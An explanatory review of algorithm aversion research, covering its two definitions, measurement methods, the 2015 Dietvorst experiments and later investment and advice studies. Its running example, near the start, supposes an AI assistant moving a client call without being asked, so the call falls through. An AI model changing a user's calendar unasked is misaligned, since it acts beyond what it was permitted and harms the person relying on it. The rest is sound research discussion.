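# Algorithm aversion: how seeing an AI system err changes people's willingness to delegate to it

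## What algorithm aversion means and how it is measured

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as the human alternative. "Algorithm" covers any mechanical procedure that produces a forecast, a recommendation or an action, from a regression formula to an AI agent with access to someone's calendar. Researchers named the reluctance in 2015 and have since run many experiments on it, with conflicting results. The results conflict partly because the term has two meanings and partly because experimenters differ in what they count as reliance.

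Suppose an AI assistant notices that two of a manager's Thursday appointments are close together and, without being asked, moves one of them, a client call, to Friday. The client is on a plane that day, so the call falls through. The manager could leave the assistant's permissions alone, let it move meetings only on request, have it propose changes for her approval, or give the calendar to a human secretary, who will also make occasional mistakes. Research on algorithm aversion is relevant to which option she chooses and whether she would have been as strict with a secretary who made the same mistake.

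### From clinical prediction to "algorithm aversion"

Research on algorithm aversion grew out of a dispute about accuracy. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the clinical method as informal human judgment, sometimes after discussion with colleagues. The mechanical method is a formal procedure, such as an equation or a table, that always gives the same answer for the same facts. Both methods can use the same facts, but they combine them differently. For example, a psychiatrist's impression that a patient seems withdrawn can go into an equation as a number.

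The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists, making their own predictions, were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed on parole but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left a sizable share of cases undecided. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades after interviewing them and looking at their personality scores, aptitude tests and an eight-page form. An equation that used only a test score and the high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

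In 1954 Meehl had about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas, and on a corrected count the formula equalled or beat the clinician in every one. A later analysis covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and Meehl report that 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side only if the gap was at least roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. In most of these studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, which makes their record look worse.

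Most professionals carried on as before. Some objected that statistics describe groups while each patient is unique. Grove and Meehl reply that few patients who asked how often an operation succeeds would accept a surgeon's answer that percentages are irrelevant because each patient is an individual. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the idea that people distrust algorithms to Meehl's remarks about sceptical experts, and note that it circulated as anecdote for decades before anyone tested it.

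Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015 in *Algorithm Aversion*, which tested one possible cause, seeing an algorithm err. The paper gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and gets to work 20 minutes late. Most people would shrug that off, but many would hesitate to use a GPS device again if it had made the same mistake. In five experiments, participants who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it.

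### A standing preference and a reaction to error

Dietvorst and his co-authors gave the name "algorithm aversion" to choosing a human forecaster over a better algorithm. They explained that people do this because they lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. Later researchers have used the term for either idea. In the broad sense, it means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs at least as well, whether or not anyone has seen the algorithm fail. In the narrow sense, it means the faster loss of confidence after an error.

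*The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from two dozen papers, and the list includes both senses of the term. In the broad sense, one team defines aversion as discounting a computer's advice more heavily than identical human advice. In the narrow sense, another defines it as ignoring a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. Recent papers still differ. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) uses the broad sense and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) the narrow one. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. Logg and her co-authors complain that other researchers nonetheless cite those experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

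A person can be averse to algorithms in one sense and not the other. Suppose two people rate their confidence in a human weather forecaster and an equally accurate computer model on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana starts at 80 for the human and 50 for the model. After both forecasters miss the same storm, her ratings fall to 70 and 40. She is averse only in the broad sense, because she prefers the human throughout but her ratings of both fell by 10 points. Ben starts at 60 for the human and 90 for the model, and after the storm his ratings fall to 55 and 65. He is averse only in the narrow sense, because his rating fell by 25 points for the model and 5 for the human, but he would still pick the model.

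The example also shows that algorithm aversion in the narrow sense takes more than the single comparison between human and algorithm that is enough to detect it in the broad sense. An experimenter needs four measurements, one for the human and one for the algorithm both before and after the error, to compare the drop for the algorithm with the drop for the human.

*Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 452 people did a forecasting task with a bonus for accuracy and an adviser who was sometimes wrong. The adviser was either a human or an algorithm, and participants either had or had not already seen how it performed. Those who had not seen it perform relied on the human and the algorithm equally, while those who had watched the adviser err relied less on the algorithm. So the narrow kind of aversion appeared without any sign of the broad kind,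 at least on an impersonal task with a checkable answer. The manager may be in the same position, since she handed over her calendar willingly and hesitated only after the lost client call.

Whether such hesitation is a mistake depends on how well the algorithm performs compared with people, which the word "aversion" tends to obscure. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, separate three situations. Avoiding the algorithm looks like an error if it generally does better than people, may or may not be an error if nobody knows which does better, and is sensible if people do better.

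Some researchers use the term only when people know that an algorithm is superior and reject it anyway. Filiz and colleagues adopt this definition in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023). They told participants that an algorithm would complete a service successfully 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time, and that they would receive €4 if the service succeeded. Choosing the human lowered the average payment by 40 cents, from €2.80 to €2.40. Nobody has given the manager such figures for her assistant and a secretary, so her caution would not count as aversion under this strict definition.

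### Four ways to measure it

Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024) conclude in *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* that researchers still do not agree on what the field's central terms mean or how to measure them. One difficulty, they note, is that studies differ in whether people evaluate an algorithm, a human adviser, their own judgment or some combination of these. Experimenters also record different behaviour. The review *Why are we averse towards Algorithms?*, which covers 84 experiments from 29 publications, treats people as averse if they choose humans over algorithms, use human support more often or judge human actions more favourably. Four measures are common.

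Dietvorst and his co-authors told participants that they would forecast the success of ten business-school students and earn $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before starting, participants had to choose whether the statistical model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten rounds. Because the choice affected their pay, it is hard to dismiss as idle opinion. However, it does not show how strongly people prefer one option. Someone who leans 51 to 49 towards the model gives the same answer as someone who would never consider a human, and a large fall in confidence does not show up if the person still chooses the same side. Because the choice is made only once, it also does not show whether people would come back to the model later.

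Results are also harder to interpret when participants choose between an algorithm and themselves. Logg and her co-authors point out that people tend to overrate their own judgment and discount advice from anyone, so preferring their own judgment to a model's may reflect self-confidence more than any view of algorithms. To avoid this problem, Logg and her co-authors compare an algorithm's advice with another person's.

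**Weight on advice.** This measure replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. A participant makes an estimate, sees a piece of advice and then gives a final estimate. Weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one of the experiments by Logg and her colleagues, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) work through a case with the same advice in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds and then moves to 155 has a weight on advice of (155 − 150) / (163 − 150) = 5/13, or about 0.38. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it. A few people move away from the advice or overshoot it, and Logg and her colleagues reset their values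 to 0 or 1. With a single randomly chosen adviser, the accurate policy is usually to average the two opinions, which is a weight of 0.5, but Logg and her colleagues report that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the advice.

To test for aversion, an experimenter gives everyone the same advice and varies only whether it is labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. Any difference in the average weight people give the advice then comes from the label. But different behaviour can produce the same average. If ten people have a mean weight of 0.4, each may have moved 40% of the way towards the advice, or four may have copied it and six ignored it. Himmelstein and Budescu's model therefore treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses.

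The measured weight also depends on how far the advice is from a person's first estimate. Across six experiments, *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to their first estimate or very far from it. Two people who trust an adviser equally can therefore have different weights because their first estimates differed. The paper also found that advice close to a person's own estimate made that person more confident even when the estimate did not move, but the formula scores such advice as ignored.

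Experimenters can measure willingness to pay by asking participants for the most they would pay for an algorithm's forecast and for a human's. Commonly, they then draw a price at random and sell the forecast at that price to anyone whose stated maximum covers it, so that nobody gains by understating. If someone offers $3 for an analyst's forecast and $2 for that of an equally accurate model, the preference for the human is worth $1. But prices also reflect beliefs about cost, and people who expect software to be cheap may offer very little for a forecast they would follow fully. Logg and her co-authors also cite earlier evidence that people make more use of advice they have paid for, so a study that charges for forecasts may overstate how far people would rely on free ones.

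The simplest way to measure algorithm aversion is to ask people how much they trust the algorithm. Dietvorst and his colleagues had participants rate their confidence in the model's and the human's estimates from 1 ("none") to 5 ("a lot"). Such ratings can detect shifts in trust too small to change a choice. In all five of these experiments, however, participants gave their ratings after choosing, and someone who has just bet on their own forecasts has a reason to report confidence that fits the bet.

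Trust and reliance can also differ. Trust is what people report, and reliance is whether they follow, adjust or ignore the output. Logg and her co-authors mention work in which people stuck with their intuition while admitting that another answer was more likely to be right. People can also keep relying on a system they say they distrust. The manager might say that she no longer trusts her assistant but leave its permissions unchanged because checking every change herself would take too long.

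### Advice, delegation and unrequested action

Each of the four measures suits some kinds of reliance better than others. If the assistant suggests moving the client call and waits for an answer, it is giving advice that the manager can ignore. If she tells it to find a new slot and it books one, she has delegated the task, and the result takes effect without her redoing the work. With the failed Friday call, she was neither taking advice nor delegating.

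Filiz and colleagues note that definitions of aversion differ on, among other things, whether an algorithm aids a decision or carries out the task automatically. Weight on advice fits studies of advice better than studies of delegation, because it requires a first estimate, and people who delegate a task usually never make one. The all-or-nothing choice is closer to delegation. For example, *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (Germann and Merkle, 2023) reports an investment experiment in which participants could tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an algorithm.

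Neither design fits unrequested action well. The user does not decide beforehand whether to rely on the assistant for that act, and may learn of it only from its consequences. The manager could forgive the assistant for picking a bad time and still object that it changed the calendar at all. She could also forbid it to move meetings unasked but keep giving it other work, and a study that measures only a single choice between human and algorithm would miss that response.

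Most experiments on algorithm aversion concern advice or requested tasks. Participants know what the algorithm will be forecasting and for how many rounds, and they usually decide how much to rely on it before its output has any effect. The manager had no chance to make that decision before her call moved to Friday, so these experiments apply to her case only by analogy.

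## The original experiments on seeing an algorithm err

Algorithm aversion got its name from five experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, with 2,367 participants in total. The researchers expected people to be willing to bet on a statistical model they had never seen make forecasts, but to switch to a less accurate human after seeing the model get some wrong. Four of the experiments compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not, and in all four, those who had seen it were less likely to choose it. The size of the drop varied considerably, and the design leaves some doubt about its cause.

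### Four groups and two forecasting tasks

In Study 1, 361 people at a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School played the part of MBA admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted how successful the person had been, as a percentile among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. The researchers told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had built a model to make the same predictions, using the records of hundreds of earlier students.

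They then split the participants at random into four groups, which differed only in what happened before the bet:

- The control group saw no forecasts at all.
- The human group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each one.
- The model group saw 15 of the model's forecasts, each with the right answer.
- The model-and-human group made 15 forecasts and saw their own answer, the model's and the right one side by side.

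Participants earned nothing for these practice rounds. They all then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay in the next ten rounds. Whatever they chose, they made all ten forecasts themselves and got no feedback on their own or the model's performance.

The other experiments varied this design. All 206 participants in Study 2 saw both forecasters, and the researchers varied how they paid for accuracy. In Study 4, the researchers matched each of 354 people with one participant from Study 1. Each person saw exactly what that participant had seen, then bet on either the model's forecasts or that participant's.

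Studies 3a and 3b used a different task and recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants predicted where a US state ranked, from 1 to 50, in the number of airline passengers who departed from it in 2011. They were given five facts about the state, including its population rank and number of major airports. There were ten practice forecasts and one paid forecast, which earned $1 if exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 3a had 410 participants. The researchers repeated it as Study 3b with 1,036 participants because similar studies they had run before 3a had given weaker results. They had set a target of 1,000 in advance. Study 3b has by far the largest sample of the five studies, so it gives the most precise estimate of the effect.

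The model was more accurate than the humans in every experiment, but it was far from perfect. In the paid rounds of Study 1, it was off by an average of 22 percentiles, compared with 27 for the participants. In Study 3b, it was off by an average of 4.3 ranks, compared with 8.3 for the participants. In the admissions task, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes (1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together) was 0.53 for the model and 0.16 for the humans. In the airline task, it was 0.92 for the model and 0.69 for the humans.

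In Study 1, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10 by betting on the model, and $1.38 by betting on themselves. A forecast earned $1 if it came within 5 percentiles of the truth, so the model was that accurate less than one time in five. Someone who watched 15 of its forecasts would typically have seen about 12 miss by more than that.

### How many people still chose the model

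Two worked examples for teaching experimental analysis give the number of participants who made each choice. *Reproducing the original findings* re-ran the analysis of Study 3b from the original data, and *An example data analysis* did the same for Study 1. Both analyses matched the published results.

| What participants had seen | Chose the model, Study 1 (MBA students) | Chose the model, Study 3b (airline passengers) |
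|---|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Human only | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| Model only | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Study 3b had two groups that had seen the model and two that had not, and pooling each pair isolates the effect of seeing it. Among participants who had not seen the model, 302 of 528 (57%) chose it, compared with 217 of 508 (43%) among those who had. The gap is 14.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

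The researchers checked the gap with a chi-squared test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if seeing the model made no difference. In that case, both pooled groups would have chosen the model at the overall rate of 519 in 1,036. About 265 of the people who had not seen the model would have chosen it, but 302 did. The test statistic is 21.7, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in a million.

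Pooling the groups by whether people had made practice forecasts of their own gives the effect of seeing the human err. Of the 520 people who had not made them, 256 (49%) chose the model, compared with 263 of the 516 who had (51%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing their own errors over ten rounds hardly moved people towards the model, even though those errors were on average about twice as large as the model's.

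These figures support a more modest conclusion than the word "aversion" suggests. More than four in ten of the participants who watched the model make ten forecasts still bet on it, although typically only one of the ten was exactly right. Each person was in only one group, so the experiment did not observe anyone changing their mind. If the groups were alike initially, seeing the model perform put off, on balance, about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have chosen it. Of those who had never seen it make a mistake, 43% also bet on themselves. Dietvorst and his co-authors acknowledge that seeing errors cannot be the only reason people avoid algorithms.

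In Study 1, the model's share fell much further, by 40 points, from 64% (116 of 181) to 24% (44 of 180). The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Study 1 had a harder task, a less accurate model, more practice rounds, ten paid forecasts instead of one, and younger participants who came to a laboratory. *Replication report resources*, which applies a replication-planning checklist to the 2015 paper, lists the task, the data, the algorithm and the study population as things that could change the result. Study 3b suggests that a minority of people stop using an algorithm after seeing it err, whereas a reader who knew only the Study 1 figures would expect most people to do so.

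### When people saw the model win

The model-and-human group is the most informative of the four because its members could compare the two forecasters directly. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people in this group (82%) saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human. Yet in Studies 1 and 3b, this group chose the model least often, though by only two percentage points. It should have chosen the model most often if people were just picking the forecaster that had done better.

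Some of these people had good reason to choose their own forecasts. In Study 1, 29 of the 90 had not seen the model outperform them, because over only 15 forecasts, luck can hide a modest advantage. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison without such participants. Those who had seen the model outperform them were still less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in Study 1 (p < .001), Study 3b (p = .002) and Study 4 (p = .022).

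In Study 3a the difference was not statistically significant. The p-value was .111, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine. The paper reports this figure in a footnote. Its abstract states without qualification that the effect held even among participants who saw the algorithm outperform the human, but only three of the four experiments support that claim. Study 3a had only 92 participants in that group. Study 3b used the same task with about two and a half times as many and found a clear difference, so the most likely explanation is that Study 3a was too small to detect an effect of this size.

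Study 2 tested whether the preference depended on how the researchers paid people. One group earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, another earned $1 for each within 20, and a third earned more the smaller their average error. People in the 20-percentile group were the least likely to choose the model. They were about as confident in the model as the others, but more confident in themselves (3.20 versus 2.67 on a five-point scale). The easier target apparently made people rate their own chances higher, even though the wider margin would also help the model.

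### Confidence and choice

Participants' choices show that they abandoned the model. Dietvorst and his co-authors explain this by saying that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human. That explanation depends on the five-point confidence ratings that participants gave afterwards. In Study 3b, average confidence in the model was 3.75 in the control group and 3.61 in the human group, but 3.34 among those who had seen only the model and 3.36 among those who had seen both. Confidence in the human stayed between 2.78 and 2.92 in all four groups.

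The other experiments had similar results. With the groups pooled as before, seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it by about 0.5 points in Study 1, 0.2 in Study 3a, 0.3 in Study 3b and 0.4 in Study 4. Seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human by 0.1 or less in Studies 1, 3a and 3b, and by about 0.2 in Study 4.

Study 4 was the only experiment in which the human was someone other than the participant, and the only one in which the fall for the human was statistically significant. In the other experiments, participants had a lifetime's experience of their own judgment and perhaps wanted to think well of it, so part of the difference between the falls may reflect how people treat themselves compared with anyone or anything else. Study 4 is the closest comparison for the manager deciding between her assistant and a secretary, and the gap between the two falls was narrower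 in that study than in Study 1.

The researchers also tested the two falls separately and found a significant fall for the model and usually no significant fall for the human, but they did not test whether one was larger than the other. One effect can be significant and another not, even when they are about the same size. The choices in Study 3b suggest that the difference there was real. Seeing the model perform cut its share of choices by 14.5 points, while seeing the human perform cut the human's share by less than 2, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

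The researchers then tested whether lower confidence explained the change in bets. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through a third variable, here confidence. In Study 3b, the 95% confidence interval for the effect through confidence in the model was −0.112 to −0.060, which excludes zero and so supports this explanation. The interval for confidence in the human was −0.033 to 0.027, which includes zero. The other three experiments showed the same pattern, so people seem to have left the model because they lost confidence in it, rather than because they gained confidence in the human. However, mediation analysis cannot rule out that some people adjusted their ratings to fit bets they had already placed.

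Lower confidence in the model only partly explained why people chose the human. Dietvorst and his co-authors sorted participants from all five experiments by the difference between their confidence ratings for the model and the human. Participants tended to choose whichever they had rated higher, but most of those who rated both equally chose the human, especially if they had seen the model perform.

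The averages in Study 3b show the same pattern. On a five-point scale, people who had seen both forecasters rated their confidence in the model at 3.36 and in themselves at 2.90. They also estimated the model's average error at 6.5 ranks and their own at 8.3. Yet 58% bet on themselves. The scale may be too coarse to record small differences in confidence, or, as the paper suggests, the ratings may not fully capture how much people dislike a model they have seen err. Some participants in Studies 1 to 3b may also have simply preferred to rely on their own work when the stakes were a dollar or less per forecast.

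The researchers could more firmly rule out the explanation that people choose the human because they hope for a perfect forecast and think only a human could produce one. In every group of Study 3b, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Among the 795 people who themselves held this view, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The drop was smaller than in the full sample but still significant (p = .027).

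### Did people react to errors or learn how accurate the model was?

The groups that saw the model err also learned about its accuracy, which most participants had greatly overestimated at first. In Study 3b, the model ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. The control group expected it to get 30 right, while participants who had watched it perform expected 15 or 16. Some loss of confidence was therefore justified.

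Expectations of the human fell by just as large a proportion. The control group expected to get 17 states exactly right, and those who had made practice forecasts expected 8 or 9, while the true figure was 2. By this measure people did learn from human mistakes, which fits poorly with the finding that their confidence in the human barely changed.

Participants' estimates in Study 1 show how such learning could change their bets. The researchers asked them how often they and the model would each come within 5 percentiles of the true value. The table compares their answers with the actual rates, calculated from the average bonuses.

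| Study 1 | Model within 5 percentiles | Participant within 5 percentiles | Model's advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group's estimate | 46.5% | 37.0% | 9.5 |
| Model group's estimate | 28.2% | 32.7% | −4.4 |
| Model-and-human group's estimate | 36.7% | 31.6% | 5.1 |
| Actual rate | 17.8% | 13.8% | 4.0 |

Participants earned $1 for each accurate forecast over ten rounds. Based on the control group's estimates, using the model would earn them about 95 cents more than using their own forecasts. Among those who had seen both forecasters, the estimated difference was 51 cents, close to the actual 40 cents. Suppose many people would give up 70 cents for the satisfaction of relying on themselves. They would choose the model when they thought its advantage was 95 cents and reject it when they thought it was 51, even if they judged an algorithm's mistakes no more harshly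 than a human's.

The model group also fits this account. Its members had seen how often the model missed but had made no forecasts of their own, so they corrected their opinion of the model more than their opinion of themselves. They came to believe, wrongly, that they forecast better than the model.

This account has difficulties. Participants gave these estimates after betting, and averages can hide large differences between individuals. It also doesn't explain why people would pay to rely on a stranger, as they would have to in Study 4, where the model's perceived advantage shrank similarly. But the design doesn't rule it out. Every group that saw the model saw an imperfect one, so no comparison separates the effect of seeing mistakes from the effect of learning how accurate the model is. A clearer test would add a group that learned the model's average error without watching it miss,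 and another that watched a nearly flawless model. Dietvorst and his co-authors expect that people would welcome a flawless model, citing the acclaim for Nate Silver's forecast of the 2012 US presidential election, which called all 50 states correctly, but they did not test this.

They also note that they did not test a model many times more accurate than the human. The humans in their experiments made between 13% and 97% more error than the model, and a large enough advantage would presumably persuade people to use it. The experiments also covered only two forecasting tasks, so they can't show how general the effect is. Several later results disagree with the 2015 paper. For example, Germann and Merkle found that investors lost confidence in an algorithm no faster than in a fund manager after seeing either one err.

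The experiments are also weak evidence about how people react to a single failure. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts in a row, most of them wrong to some degree, and the researchers recorded only one decision at the end. Some people may have given up on the model after its first bad miss and others only after many. The manager, by contrast, saw one bad result from an assistant she had already trusted with her calendar. If it had handled most of her earlier appointments well, she could weigh that record against the lost client call, whereas participants had only the model's practice forecasts to judge it by.

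Finally, participants had to make a single all-or-nothing choice, so they could not use the model for some forecasts and overrule it for others. Some of the 57% who rejected it in Study 3b after seeing it perform might have accepted a compromise. In a 2018 study, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts.

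## Whether people really abandon algorithms faster than humans

The 2015 experiments give only a rough answer to whether people abandon algorithms faster than humans, because the humans made larger errors than the model and were usually the participants themselves. Researchers have since matched human and algorithm more closely. Some found that reliance on the algorithm fell faster than reliance on the human, and others found no difference.

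### What a fair test requires

A fair test needs the four measurements described earlier, and the human and the algorithm must make the same errors. If the algorithm made a worse mistake, a sharper fall in reliance on it would be reasonable. Researchers can keep the errors the same by showing everyone the same forecasts, labelled as coming from either a human or an algorithm.

Researchers who measure reliance only after an error can miss a faster drop in reliance on the algorithm. Suppose participants at first move 60% of the way towards an algorithm's advice and 40% of the way towards an expert's, and after the same bad forecast they move 30% of the way towards either. Reliance on the algorithm has fallen by 30 points and reliance on the expert by 10, but the researchers would see only that both are now at 30%.

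Few experiments meet this standard. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) notes that few researchers have repeated even the basic sequence of the 2015 study, in which people watch an algorithm perform and then decide whether to rely on it.

### Fund managers and investment algorithms

Even a good investment strategy sometimes loses money. Merkle (2020), in *Robo-advice and the future of delegated investment*, points out that if people quickly lose confidence in an algorithm, they will not stay long with a robo-adviser, a program that recommends a portfolio to its customers. Germann and Merkle tested whether investors react this way. The young adults in their experiment tied their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. They cared about returns but had no strong preference between the two, and they lost confidence in the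 algorithm no faster than in the manager.

According to Merkle, investors favoured the algorithm both at the start and in the long run, but fewer followed it for a time after seeing investment mistakes. This fits with the finding that investors did not abandon the algorithm faster than human fund managers, if the managers also lose followers after a bad result. An experiment without a human manager would have shown only the temporary drop, which researchers could easily have called algorithm aversion.

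Participants were nonetheless slow to move to the algorithm, which Germann and Merkle attribute to their difficulty in telling skill from luck. Suppose, for example, that an algorithm earns on average 1 percentage point more per round than a fund manager, and that the returns of each have a standard deviation of 6 points. If the returns are independent and normally distributed, the gap between them in any round has a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. The algorithm then does worse than the manager in about 45% of rounds, and after 25 rounds the manager still has a 28% chance of being ahead overall. An investor who goes by results will often stay with the manager too long, but would make the same mistake in choosing between two humans, so people can be slow to adopt a better algorithm without being averse to algorithms.

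This experiment only partly meets the standard. It compares the algorithm with another person rather than with the participant's own judgment, and it pays people according to their choices. But the algorithm was better than the manager, so their records were not equal.

Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021) did equalise the records in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*. Participants recruited through Mechanical Turk played four investment games of 24 rounds each, two with human fund managers and two with algorithms. In each round, they predicted the fund's return on a scale from −6% to +6%, decided whether to invest, and then saw the actual return. The human managers' returns came from real people who had picked stocks in an earlier pilot. The researchers constructed nearly identical returns for the algorithms, with a correlation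 above 0.97, so each participant saw almost the same gains and losses from a human and from an algorithm.

The 103 participants in the final sample treated the algorithms and the humans much alike. On average, they invested with the algorithms in about 1 percentage point more of the rounds, a difference of less than half a round out of 48 and well within chance. Individuals differed much more than the average suggests, with 45 investing more often with the humans, 46 more often with the algorithms and 12 equally often with both.

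Participants made a new prediction every round, so the experiment also recorded how they reacted when a fund did worse than they had predicted. They did not lower their next prediction noticeably more for an algorithm than for a human. For a participant with no leaning either way, the estimated extra cut for an algorithm was 0.008 percentage points, with a standard error about twice as large.

Participants who invested less with the algorithms lowered their predictions for those algorithms more after bad rounds, but the effect was small. The researchers estimate that someone one standard deviation more averse cut the next prediction for an algorithm by about 0.07 points more, relative to the cut for a human. Fenneman and colleagues conclude that averse people give more weight to an algorithm's failures. That reasoning may be partly circular, because the researchers classified people as averse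 by how often they invested, and people who lower their predictions for an algorithm will also invest in it less.

The order of the games made a larger difference. Participants who began with an algorithm invested with algorithms 6.9 points more often than with humans, while those who began with a human invested with algorithms 3.3 points less often. The experiment would probably have found algorithm aversion if everyone had started with a human manager, and the opposite if everyone had started with an algorithm. The researchers had not preregistered a hypothesis about order, so the result needs repeating.

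This is the best-matched comparison, but it concerns disappointing returns rather than obvious mistakes. Returns averaged zero over each game, and a participant who saw a fund lose 3% could not tell whether the manager had chosen badly or been unlucky.

### The same bad forecast under two labels

Experiments on advice can make a mistake much more obvious. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not find algorithm aversion in the broad sense, as people did not generally use human advice more than automated advice. It did find aversion in the narrow sense, a stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. As Gill and colleagues describe the experiment, after a round of poor advice, participants cut the weight they gave to an algorithm's advice considerably more sharply than the weight they gave to a human expert's.

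Gill and colleagues report a similar result from a 2022 study of financial forecasting by Chacon, Kausel and Reyes, in which reliance on algorithmic advice fell faster after errors than reliance on human advice did. The financial setting alone therefore cannot explain why the experiments with fund managers found no difference.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, came close to the ideal design and did not find that reliance fell faster for an algorithm than for a human. Their participants ran an imaginary flood-protection organisation and forecast how high a river would rise. They lost 50 tokens for every centimetre by which their sandbags were too high or too low. In each of ten rounds they made a forecast, saw some advice, gave a final forecast and then learned the true level. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and the rest that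 it came from a human expert, but both groups saw the same advice. The advice in the first round was badly wrong, and participants who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens. They learned of the error only after giving their final forecast, so the first round measured their reliance before they saw the error and the second measured it afterwards.

Between those two rounds, the change in weight on advice differed between the groups by only 0.007 in the algorithm's favour, after adjustment for age and gender. After further adjustment for initial expectations, the difference was 0.076 in the expert's favour. Neither difference was statistically significant.

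The sample was too small for this result to count strongly against the idea that people lose trust in algorithms faster. Only 84 people contributed to the comparison, and the first estimate had a standard error of 0.137, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.28. That interval is wide compared with the average weight on advice, 0.36, so the experiment might have missed a large difference in either direction between the weight lost by the algorithm and by the expert. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have shown a difference. Participants could also see the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have made one terrible forecast look like an exception.

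Researchers often cite older work on automated aids to support the claim that people abandon algorithms faster than humans. In 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues compared how useful people thought human and automated aids were in a visual detection task. *Blame the machine?* (2022), an experiment on personnel decisions, cites that work as evidence that people see an algorithm's errors as disproportionately worse than a human's. Gill and colleagues cite a 2003 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues, among others, as suggesting that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err. Perceived severity of errors and stated trust are only indirect evidence of how much people will use an aid.

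### Mixed results and partial replications

A 1999 study by Dijkstra examined how people respond to incorrect advice from an expert system, a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment. Logg and colleagues cite it as evidence that people still preferred algorithmic output after seeing the algorithm err, while Leffrang and colleagues cite it as a warning against blind trust, because nearly 80% of participants wrongly agreed with a flawed criminal-law system. People who agree with bad advice may have forgiven the error or failed to notice it. If they didn't notice it, their agreement doesn't show how they react to seeing an algorithm fail.

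The experiment by Berger and colleagues, which found the narrow kind of aversion without the broad kind, also appears on both sides. It includes all four measurements, although the before and after measurements came from different people. Yet Gill and colleagues list the paper among those in which good performance increased reliance, and Leffrang and colleagues cite its finding that people relied more on an algorithm they had seen learn and improve. The two findings are compatible, because someone may stop using an algorithm that keeps making the same kind of error but keep using one that is visibly improving.

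*Blame the machine?* partly replicates the 2015 design. Its 288 participants, mostly young professionals and graduate students in Germany, could delegate a personnel decision to an algorithm. For some the decision was whom to promote, and for others whom to dismiss. Only some in each group could test the algorithm first. The researchers expected more people to delegate dismissals, to avoid blame, but found that this tendency depended heavily on whether people had tested the algorithm and on how much they trusted human and machine forecasts. The experiment varied exposure to the algorithm but not to a human forecaster, so it can show how testing an algorithm affects delegation but not whether people forgive humans more readily.

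The same limitation applies to experiments in which the only alternative is the participant's own judgment. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024), 288 people forecast stock prices with help from an algorithm. Some had an algorithm whose forecasts were off by 4.9% on average, and others had one that was off by 18.4%. Everyone knew the figure for their own algorithm. With either algorithm, participants who first practised on ten stocks relied on it less than those who did not.

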